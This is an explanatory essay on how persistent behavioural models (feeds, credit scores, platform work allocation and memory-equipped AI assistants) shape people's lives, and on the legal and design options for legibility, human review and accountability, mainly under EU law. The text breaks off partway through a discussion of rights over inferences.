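# Legibility, human review and accountability for systems that shape people's lives without asking about each decision

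## What a persistent behavioural model is and how it acts

A persistent behavioural model is a stored or learned representation of one person, which an organisation builds from their past behaviour and reuses to predict or influence what they do next. Lenders, social media companies, delivery platforms and the makers of AI assistants all keep such models. They use some of these models a few times a year and others hundreds of times a day, and they rarely ask the person about each use.

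The operator (the organisation that runs the system and sets what it optimises) often relies on standing permission, a general consent that the person gave once and that lets the system act repeatedly without asking again. Per-decision authorisation is stricter, because the person agrees only to one particular act, such as a single purchase.

*Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and colleagues, 2021) defines a model of a person as a data structure that an institution creates for its own purpose. Even a file with a name, a birth date and an address fits this definition. Such a file holds mostly what the person declared, and a behavioural model adds inferences about things the person did not tell the system. In the research the paper reviews, psychologists predicted personality traits from Facebook likes, spending records and smartphone data with some accuracy, and signs of depression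 from the language people use on Facebook, but had less success predicting intelligence.

### From a log to a prediction

A persistent behavioural model is built from a log of behaviour. For TikTok and YouTube, Mbioh's *Beyond Possessive Agency* lists deliberate acts, such as likes, comments and subscriptions, and a longer set of traces that people leave without meaning to: whether they finished a video or skipped ahead, how long they hovered over a thumbnail, how fast they scrolled, and what time of day it was. The platforms also record the device, location, language and connection speed.

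Software then condenses the log into features or a learned vector. Features are named quantities, such as the share of cooking videos that a user finished last month. A learned vector is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that no engineer names or chooses. Training adjusts the numbers until people who behave alike have similar lists. In a common design, every video has a vector too, and the system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. A higher total means a higher predicted chance of a click. For example, with only two positions, a user at (0.8, 0.1) gets a total of 0.74 with a video at (0.9, 0.2) and 0.17 with a video at (0.1, 0.9). The system can then rank the two videos for her without anyone having recorded that she likes cooking.

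Mbioh describes two stages. The company first trains its model offline on billions of past interactions. When someone opens the app, the system uses that model to pick candidates from the whole catalogue and rank them for that person.

Mbioh points out that a single user's behaviour is too sparse and noisy to predict much, and that the patterns become stable only when a platform pools the behaviour of millions. So a prediction about one person is largely a claim about people whose recorded behaviour resembles hers. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that her label can change because other people's behaviour does. A system may label someone a woman because she clicks on what women typically click on, but if the other women move on to something else and she doesn't, the label may change to man.

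Finally, the system logs the user's reaction to what it displayed, and later training uses that reaction. A video that was never displayed produces no reaction, so the log partly reflects the operator's own earlier choices. Partly to collect reactions they would otherwise miss, operators display some items whose appeal is uncertain. Multi-armed bandits, a family of techniques that Mbioh names, do this.

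### One changed weight

A feed ranks posts by a score, and the score is a weighted sum of predicted actions. A simple version with three actions looks like this:

score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (share weight × chance of a share) + (long-view weight × chance of a long view)

The model of the person estimates the chance of each action, and the operator sets the weights according to how much it values each one. Mbioh reproduces a simplified TikTok formula of the same form, which the *New York Times* reported in 2021. The formula multiplies predicted likes, comments, playing time and plays by their respective weights and adds the results.

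In this invented example, three posts compete for the top of a feed belonging to a user named Ruth. The weights for clicks and long views stay at 1. The share weight starts at 1, and then the operator's engineers raise it to 5 for all users because they want posts to reach more people.

| Post | Chance of click | Chance of share | Chance of long view | Score at share weight 1 | Score at share weight 5 |
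|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Friend's holiday photos | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Quarrel at a council meeting | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The change moves the quarrel from last to first in Ruth's feed, displacing the cooking lesson. Any share weight above 4 would have done this. The model's estimates about Ruth have not changed, and none of the engineers has looked at her account or formed any view of her. A second invented user, Colin, has the same numbers as Ruth except that his chance of sharing the quarrel is 0.01. The quarrel's score for him rises from 0.41 to 0.45, so it stays last and his feed keeps its old order. The same global change reorders Ruth's feed but not Colin's because their estimated chances of sharing the quarrel differ by three percentage points, a difference neither of them knows about.

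The change may also be hard to undo. Suppose Ruth now sees quarrels at the top of her feed every day and watches some of them to the end. The system raises its estimated probability of a long view from 0.10 to 0.20. The engineers then change their minds and return the share weight to 1. The quarrel still ranks first, with a score of 0.54 against 0.53 for the cooking lesson. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, and the size of such effects in real feeds has to be measured.

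### Four kinds of system

The credit score is the oldest kind and the easiest to picture. A lender or credit bureau uses a person's record of payments and debts to estimate the chance that she will fail to repay. The score stays in the background until she applies for something, such as a loan. It then strongly affects whether she gets it, at a moment she knows about. Risk scores in insurance, welfare offices and criminal courts work similarly.

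A recommendation feed like Ruth's has no such moment. Each ordering of posts is trivial by itself, and the next one replaces it within minutes. Any effect the feed has on her life comes from many of these orderings added together.

Workplace algorithms that assign jobs fall somewhere in between. A delivery platform logs where its couriers are, which offers they accept, how quickly they finish and how customers rate them, and its software uses this record to choose who gets the next order. The stakes are high because these choices affect couriers' wages, but a courier who isn't getting orders can't easily tell whether demand is low or the software has ranked them low.

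The newest kind is the AI assistant with a memory, which acts on a person's behalf under a standing permission. The main examples are OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, both launched in September 2026. The user gives a dot a goal and sets boundaries for what it may do on its own, and the dot then works in the background (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). A dot told to watch an internet bill, for instance, will flag a price rise and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can also draw on what ChatGPT remembers about the user, and they can browse, send email and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened Dots to its $20-a-month subscribers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that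 dots will "find ways to help before you ask".

Muse is similar, and free for most uses. Meta's launch statement, *Introducing Muse*, describes an agent that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details that a person mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends, who have presumably given no permission for this, before it sends dinner invitations.

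Both companies have kept per-decision authorisation for certain acts:

- Muse checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users can see an audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget specific things.
- Users decide whether Muse may read their mail or also send it. They can also give Muse an email address of its own and forward single messages to it, which spares them from opening the whole inbox, as Bell (2026), in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse*, explains.
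- With Dots, the user approves every purchase, and can see and remove the tasks that a dot is working on or monitoring in the background.
- Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, adds that a dot's unprompted research uses read-only tools, that users can write rules which block certain actions or require approval for them, and that sensitive jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user.

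These controls are real, but approval comes only after the system has made earlier choices that also matter. In one of the launch demonstrations that Keverenge describes, a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot waits for her approval before it places the order. She authorises the purchase, but she is not asked whether to treat her evening as a missed dinner, or which two meals to suggest out of everything the city's restaurants offer. The standing permission covers the shortlist, which is arguably where most of the influence lies.

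Public criticism has concentrated on access and security. In ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, said he would not trust Meta with so much personal information. Patrick Wardle, who co-founded a foundation for the security of Apple devices, warned that attackers could hijack a user's digital life through the agent. Those worries are serious, but making the agent perfectly secure would not change its role in drawing up the shortlist.

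### Explicit and implicit profiles

A system can store its model of a person as an explicit or an implicit profile. An explicit profile is a list of facts or labels that someone could print out. An implicit profile consists of patterns inside a trained model that aren't written down in any file.

The line between them differs from the line between what people declare and what systems infer. Slavkovik and colleagues observe that a social media platform holds two profiles of each user, one that the user edits and shows to others, and one to which the platform adds traits it has inferred. An inferred label such as "interested in fitness" is still explicit, because it sits in a database under the user's name. The pair of numbers (0.8, 0.1) is a harder case. An operator can print it, but the user learns nothing from the printout, because the numbers have meaning only in relation to the rest of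 the trained model.

ChatGPT's memory mixes the two in a single product. Its newer memory system, Dreaming, combines information from a user's past conversations and updates it automatically, while the older one relied mainly on facts that users had asked it to remember, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. OpenAI gives users a written summary that they can correct, which is an explicit and fairly readable profile. However, OpenAI's help page warns that the summary may not include every detail or source that the memory can draw on. Selecting "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but doesn't delete its source. Turning memory off deletes the remembered information in the summary but leaves the past chats in place.

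Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an operator can rebuild a deleted model as long as the underlying traces exist, and that a person can change the model only by lastingly changing her own behaviour. The second claim seems too strong for ChatGPT, where typing a correction has at least some effect. It better fits the case they mainly had in mind, a model that many companies assemble together from traded data and that the person cannot edit.

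Researchers can partly inspect implicit profiles. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for reading a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Researchers have found that concepts such as sentiment and political belief often correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A simple statistical model called a probe can learn to detect such a direction, and researchers can change the network's output by pushing the activations along it. Other methods translate activations into ordinary sentences. Most of the existing interfaces surveyed in the paper serve expert auditors, and few are useful to lay people. The paper's suggestion that users might inspect a system's internal model of them is still speculative.

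### Legibility and accountability

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers made a population readable to officials who wanted to tax or conscript it. A persistent behavioural model makes people readable to its operator in much the same way. In the debate about these models, however, legibility means the degree to which an affected person can find out what the model holds about them, what the system does with that information, and how to change it.

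The word means little without all of that. If the operator had shown Ruth every probability in the table, she would have seen the same numbers before and after the engineers raised the share weight, and they would not have helped her understand why her feed had filled with quarrels.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than everyday use, where the word can mean anything from honesty to punishment, and it helps identify what is missing in a particular case. For Ruth's feed, the actor could be the engineer who changed the weight, the manager who wanted more sharing, or the company as a whole. The forum could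 be a court, a regulator, or Ruth herself, but Ruth can't ask questions because she doesn't know that anything happened.

### Three questions and five views

A persistent behavioural model raises three questions: what would make it legible to the person it describes, what a right to human review would involve, and who should answer for outcomes when the influence behind them is pervasive but invisible. Human review here means that a person with the information, time and authority to change an automated outcome reconsiders it. The question about review is difficult because review needs an outcome to examine, and lawyers disagree about whether a feed ever produces a "decision".

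People who have thought about these questions fall roughly into five camps, though some belong to more than one:

- Every decision that significantly affects a person should carry individual rights, among them human review and contestation, which is a challenge by that person to the outcome, its grounds or the rule behind it.
- People should be able to see and correct the model itself, since a right that begins with a decision comes too late when the system acts all day long.
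- Public bodies should oversee the whole system, because the effects of something like a changed weight are spread over millions of people and may not be visible in any one person's case.
- Operators should owe duties to the people they model and should pay for the harm they cause, whether or not those people ever come to understand the model.
- A general right to human review is a mistake, because reviewers cost time and money and may well make decisions worse.

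## The view that each decision should carry individual rights

People who want rights attached to each decision start from due process, the old idea that an official who uses power against someone owes that person notice, reasons, a chance to answer, and a review by someone with no stake in the result. They think the same should hold when software refuses a loan, cuts a benefit or closes a driver's account.

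Someone who holds this view can accept systems that act without asking, because due process doesn't require a person's agreement to each decision. A benefits office, for example, can stop a claimant's payments without her agreement. But it must be able to justify that decision in her particular case, and it can't do so by pointing to a general consent she gave years ago. In Bovens's terms, she can call the actor, here the office, before a forum herself instead of waiting for a regulator to investigate.

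### Hearings that change nothing

Much of the case for hearings rests on accuracy. People know things about themselves that an official's file leaves out, so listening to them prevents mistakes. The US Supreme Court built this into a test in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how far an extra procedure would reduce it, and the cost of that procedure to the government. Roughly, the government owes someone an extra procedure when

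(drop in the chance of an error) × (harm an error does) > (cost of the procedure per case)

Suppose an agency's software stops 1,000 people's benefits and gets 20 of them wrong. Hearings cost $200 each and would catch half the errors, lowering each person's chance of a wrongful stop by 0.01. If a wrongful stop does $5,000 worth of harm, each hearing prevents an average of $50 in harm, less than it costs, so by this comparison the agency owes nobody a hearing. It would do better to spend $30,000 on testing the software, if the tests found the same ten errors.

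Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus* (1976) that this kind of arithmetic leaves out the dignity of the person affected. In the example, the agency made no error in 980 people's cases. On what lawyers call the dignitary view, it still owes those people reasons and a hearing, because it has changed how they will live and they are capable of asking why.

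This argument is more pressing for persistent behavioural models, because their predictions rest largely on other people's records. A lender may refuse someone because people with her spending pattern tend to default, and the lender may be right about those people. At a hearing, someone has to consider her own case. The hearing will sometimes also correct the prediction, for instance if she missed payments because her bank had frozen the wrong account. But on the dignitary view, she has a claim to a hearing even if her explanation would not change her score.

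The argument from dignity seems persuasive as a reason to think that powerful organisations owe people something, but it is much weaker on how much they owe. A phone call, a letter and a full tribunal all express some respect, and it isn't obvious which of them dignity requires. Henry Friendly, a federal judge, listed the possible ingredients of a fair hearing in *Some Kind of Hearing* (1975), from an unbiased tribunal to a public audience, and thought that few cases needed all of them. Someone still has to choose which ones to provide, and cost becomes relevant again in that choice. The argument can also count against offering a review, because a reviewer who reads the result off a screen and has no power to change it arguably shows a person less respect than an honest refusal would.

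### When code makes the rules

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, applied due process to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her main example is the system Colorado used to decide who could get Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Between 2004 and 2007, its programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the code. One denied treatment to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in federal or state law.

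American law protects people from bad rules and from bad individual decisions in separate ways. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, and it has to offer hearings to people whose cases it decides. Citron argues that a system like Colorado's bypasses both protections. A programmer changes the policy without consulting anyone, and the software then applies the change to each claimant without recording reasons that a hearing could examine.

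Citron proposes that such systems keep an audit trail of the rules they apply to each person, so that agencies can give the real reasons in their notices. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and would explain in writing how much they relied on the computer. Agencies would also test their software, publish its source code, and leave decisions that require discretion to people.

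Several of these remedies rightly have little to do with individual hearings. A claimant who wins gets her own benefits back, but the faulty rule keeps denying benefits to other people until someone changes the code. So even a writer who starts from due process ends up wanting something closer to public oversight of the whole system.

Another difficulty is that constitutional due process in the United States binds governments, not private companies such as lenders and delivery platforms. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, both law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that legislators should create a similar right against private companies, in addition to systemic regulation. American law already has precedents, including the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, which contains most of the elements of due process. The Act gives cardholders 60 days to dispute a billing error and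 requires the card issuer to acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles.

Kaminski and Urban sort rights of this kind along two dimensions. The first is whether the legislature writes out steps and deadlines or states a general standard and leaves companies to fill in the rest. The second is whether it provides only a procedure or also specifies when the challenger should win. The billing law is detailed and defines "billing error". The comparable right in European data protection law, "to contest the decision", has no deadline, form or test for success.

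Without a test for when a challenge succeeds, a right to contest a decision leaves open which arguments, if proved, would oblige the decision-maker to change it. Someone refused credit could argue that the data were wrong, that the data were right but the score misjudges her, or that no lender should use postcodes at all.

### Article 22, element by element

The best-known legal form of this view is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. That law barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred public offices and private bodies from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave people a right to know and contest the reasoning that computers applied to them. In 1995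 the EU's Data Protection Directive turned the idea into a general right. The European Commission worried at the time that officials would give a computer's result too much weight because it looks objective, and would stop taking responsibility themselves. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept this right.

Article 22 covers a case only if it has all of these features:

- There is a decision. In its SCHUFA ruling of 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that even a credit score can count as one, if the lender draws strongly on it.
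- The decision is solely automated, which means that no human had a meaningful part in it. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that a token review doesn't count, so a clerk who approves every score leaves the decision solely automated.
- The decision has a legal effect, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit, or it affects the person in a "similarly significant" way. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

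The authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, as Rijo notes, although it is worded as a person's right not to be subject to such decisions. That wording could also mean that a company may automate until somebody objects, but under a prohibition the company is in breach from its first automated refusal, even if the applicant doesn't know about the article.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. It may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

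A company that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person have a human intervene, give her side and challenge the result. These correspond to the reviewer, hearing and appeal of due process. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain its own safeguards. Other articles provide for notice and reasons by requiring companies to disclose that they make such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

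Breaching the article can lead to a large fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million, the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026). The authority had examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022 after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the official notice from the board of European data protection authorities,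 also lists a breach of the duty to inform people when collecting their data.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, no human reviewed Uber's automated blocking of drivers, and Uber has appealed the fine. The lack of review made the case easy in at least one respect, because nobody had to argue about whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful. But a driver who lost an account in 2018 waited eight years for the authority's ruling, and a fine doesn't restore the account. The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for workers like these by requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account.

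### What an explanation has to contain

Companies and their customers argued for years about what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. The Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had used an automated check and judged the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result and did not get a useful answer.

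The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to get this result from the person's data. Handing over the algorithm or another complex formula isn't enough, because the person can't understand it, and neither is describing every step in the calculation. The agency must explain just as much when the system is complex. One acceptable method might be to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could write that the same application would have passed with two fewer missed payments last year.

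The Court treated the right to an explanation as a means of using the rights in Article 22, including the right to contest a decision, since a person can hardly dispute a decision whose grounds she doesn't know. A workable test of any explanation is therefore whether she could use it to argue back. A printout of a learned vector such as (0.8, 0.1) would plainly fail. The sentence about missed payments would pass, because she could use it to argue that one of the missed payments was the bank's mistake. It wouldn't help her show that the agency gives missed payments too much weight, since for that she would need to know how other applicants fared.

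Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. The Court did not reject such claims, but it required a company to give any information it considers secret to the competent authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation and decides how much she gets to see. National law can't make trade secrets prevail as a rule, which Austrian law had come close to doing. On 28 May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and, as Rijo reports, ordered a credit agency to supply a proper explanation within four weeks.

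The procedure seems fair, but it takes a lot of work, because an official or a judge has to study the secret material in each disputed case. It probably suits credit refusals better than decisions that happen hundreds of times a day.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act added a further right to an explanation, which covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. Annex III of the Act lists the relevant uses, including recruitment, the management of workers, credit scoring, access to public benefits, policing and migration. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

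Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank can't escape it by putting a loan officer between the score and the refusal. This closes the most obvious gap in Article 22. But Article 86 gives only a right to an explanation, not a right to human review or to contest the decision. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't cover ordinary recommendation feeds. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the high-risk list, but the final law left them out.

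It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. Under the Act's original timetable, it applied from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then negotiated amendments that postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Council was due to approve the amendments on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so its formal date is still August 2026. However, the provision that makes an Annex III system "high-risk" is in that chapter. A person who demanded an explanation today would probably be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so 2 December 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

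### The dispute over reform

While the AI Act was adding rights, the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it describes as simplification. The proposal replaces the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions with rules on when a company may make them. Its preamble describes such decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* (2026), a position paper from a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the package as a whole goes well beyond simplification and weakens key safeguards against abuse.

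The new wording, "allowed only if A, B or C", logically permits the same decisions as "forbidden unless A, B or C". The change would matter in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and have less reason to read the conditions of a permission that way. It would also make it harder for someone to argue that the law had given her a right.

The Council's first compromise text dropped the changes to Article 22's structure, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomes their removal. In April the country chairing the Council explained, in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), that several national governments had asked for this and that the compromise kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The draft of 21 May, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), accordingly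 puts the right not to be subject to such decisions back into the preamble.

But the drafts kept another of the Commission's changes, to the exception for contracts, which may well matter more. The data protection authorities have read "necessary" strictly, so automation doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would work. Their example of a case that might pass is an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post. The preamble in the Council of the European Union's draft of 22 June says that a company may rely on the exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The company should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but it would no longer have to compare them with a decision by a human.

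Loans, insurance and platform work all involve contracts, so the exception could grow to include much of what the prohibition now covers. The safeguards would remain, and a refused applicant could still ask for human review. In practice, though, the rule for these decisions would shift from requiring human review first to providing it on request. Uber's conduct would presumably still have been unlawful under the looser test, since its drivers got no human review. Verdier's stronger principle, that a human should look before the software acts, would lose much of its legal support.

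The governments' ambassadors were due to approve the June draft, but the item came off the agenda and passed to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations*. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the governments considered another version on 7 October without adopting it, then agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. The June wording on Article 22 may have changed by then, since negotiators were still amending the GDPR part of the text in October. The only late GDPR amendment Rijo describes concerns a Commission report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate, not Article 22.

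Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) links Germany's vote to the lack of an impact assessment and to the rules on cookies, so Germany's vote had little to do with automated decisions.

None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. The signs so far favour the existing safeguards. A joint draft report by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely keeps the protections on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package, so the final text could differ considerably from that report.

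### Other models

Elsewhere legislators have mostly started from permission and added rights to it.

| Law | Starting point for significant automated decisions | What the affected person can demand | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Forbidden, with exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, contestation | 25 May 2018 |
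| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Permitted, except where sensitive data are involved | Information about the decision, a chance to give her view, human intervention, contestation | 5 February 2026 |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Permitted after notice | An explanation, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a human | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: 2026 law replacing the 2024 AI Act | Permitted after notice | After an adverse decision, an explanation, correction of wrong data and human review | 1 January 2027 |
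| Australia: 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act | Permitted | Nothing about her own case | 10 December 2026 |

The British safeguards look almost the same as the European ones on paper. But a British company no longer has to fit a decision into one of three exceptions before automating it, so the person affected has to notice the decision and object. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to stop companies from counting a token check as a human decision, or to allow it.

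Under the rules of California's privacy regulator, a human is involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This covers most of what genuine review requires, but it doesn't require enough time for each case, so a reviewer with 200 cases a day could satisfy it on paper. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and expressly exclude advertising.

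Colorado, whose benefits software had been Citron's main example, passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and, faced with complaints about cost, replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law drops the duty of care, which was the systemic part of the original, but keeps the individual rights to notice, explanation and human review.

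Australia requires the least. From 10 December 2026, organisations that use computer programs to make decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or interests must say so in their privacy policies and list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to a decision that a human then makes. But a woman whose bank refuses her credit won't learn why from the policy, and the new duty gives her no right to ask a human to review the decision.

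## The view that people should see and correct the model of them

Few people would appeal against the order of posts in a feed, because it changes within minutes. But the system's model of a person lasts longer and shapes later outputs too, so some people would give users the right to see and correct that model instead of rights over each decision.

Correcting a model can also save a lot of effort. Suppose an assistant has a mistaken note that a user is vegetarian and draws on it in five answers a week. Correcting the note once would save her from having to dispute 260 answers over a year. People who have given a system standing permission to act for them also have reason to want to know what information it is using.

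### Scrutable user models

Computer scientists were discussing this view before social media feeds existed. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, defined a user model as any individual, dynamic and explicit model that a system holds about its user, and argued that users should be able to scrutinise it. In her example, Jane reads a personalised electronic newspaper whose headlines include news of a Flipper film. Jane should be able to trace this headline to the high ratings she gave similar children's films. She should also be able to find out that an online service shared her film orders with the newspaper, which she might not have expected.

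A system can give answers like these only if it keeps its evidence. Kay's group at the University of Sydney developed a representation called accretion, which lets the interface show what the system has concluded about a user, which sources it used and how it interpreted them. A learned vector has no such record, because training blends all the evidence into the same few hundred numbers. Kay defined scrutability only for explicit models, so her definition covers only part of what operators now hold.

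Her main argument was about control. People who know that software has adapted a screen to them wonder what someone else would see, and whether they are missing something. Tutor3, a web-based teaching program from the same group, let students check. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes how the program asked students about their aims and background, then added or removed passages based on their answers. A link, "How was this page adapted to you?", opened a list of the answers that had affected the page. Another click showed the added text in green and the omitted text in red.

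The red text was probably the more useful of the two, since nobody can spot a missing paragraph by reading the page. Tutor3 was a working system, although three of its five test users needed help finding the link. But its model contained only the students' own answers, so it had no inferences to explain.

### Four levels of legibility

A person may be able to see or change four things about a model:

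- **Data:** what the system has recorded about her.
- **Inferences:** what it has concluded from the data.
- **Effects:** how each inference changes what the system does.
- **Control:** whether she can change the data, an inference or its use, and have later outputs change to match.

Helen, an invented user, is an accountant who has used an AI assistant for a year. In March she mentioned that she drives her mother to dialysis on Thursdays. In May, late at night, she complained that her manager's job looked exhausting. In September she asks the assistant to find accounting vacancies, and it lists nine, none of them senior.

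The data include Helen's two remarks, and the system has inferred from them that she is short of time and doesn't want a management job. Suppose she can read all of this. She finds nothing to correct, because she made both remarks and both inferences are more or less true. But she still doesn't know why the list contains no senior posts. There may have been none that week, or she may lack the experience.

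To find out, she would have to compare her list with the one she would have got without the inferences. In this example, either inference alone would make the assistant leave out senior posts.

| Inferences the assistant uses | Senior posts in Helen's list |
|---|---|
| Short of time, and doesn't want a management job | 0 |
| Short of time | 0 |
| Doesn't want a management job | 0 |
| Neither | 12 |

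If Helen deletes one inference to test its effect, nothing changes, and she will wrongly conclude that it had none. With 20 inferences there are more than a million combinations (2²⁰), so she can't try them all. An interface meant to explain the effects of inferences could compare only some of these combinations, and they could easily be the wrong ones.

In *Towards a Unified User Modeling Language for Engineering Human Centered AI Systems*, Conrardy, Capozucca and Cabot (2025) loaded a readable user profile into a chatbot's instructions and asked it for exercises to gain muscle. For a 30-year-old man with paraplegia, the chatbot recommended seated shoulder presses and rows. For an 80-year-old man, it suggested talking to a doctor first, then doing light exercises such as bodyweight squats. Both answers look sensible, but neither man could tell from his own answer how much the profile had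 changed it.

Control also includes limiting how the system uses a fact, which is different from correcting or deleting it. Helen may want the assistant to remember her Thursdays when it books appointments but ignore them when it looks for jobs.

Even a complete view of her own model would leave out the operator's settings, such as the share weight that reordered Ruth's feed.

### Rights over inferences

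Kay noted in 2001 that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive already entitled people to their data in an intelligible form, with any available information about its source. The right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR continues this. Anyone can ask an operator for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the operator normally has to answer within a month. Under the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, the answer should also cover the person's profile and the segments the operator has placed them in.

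On paper, Helen can get both the data and the inferences, but she has a much weaker claim to know the effects. The duty to explain the logic, which the Court of Justice interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, clearly applies only to automated decisions with significant consequences, and a list of job suggestions probably isn't one.

Her claim to the inferences may also be weaker than it looks. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data. The GDPR's rights to see, correct, delete and transfer data all apply less fully to them, and operators can often invoke their own interests, such as trade secrets, against a request. They attribute this to the Court of Justice, which has treated data protection law as a check on the data that go into an evaluation and left the evaluation itself to other laws.

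One of the cases they rely on, Nowak (2017), concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, but that the right to correct data did not let him correct his wrong answers. By similar reasoning, Helen could correct the day of her mother's dialysis but might struggle to correct the conclusion that she is short of time.

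Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore propose a new right that would cover high-risk inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages her reputation, or if it is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision. Before drawing such inferences, the operator would have to show:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for them
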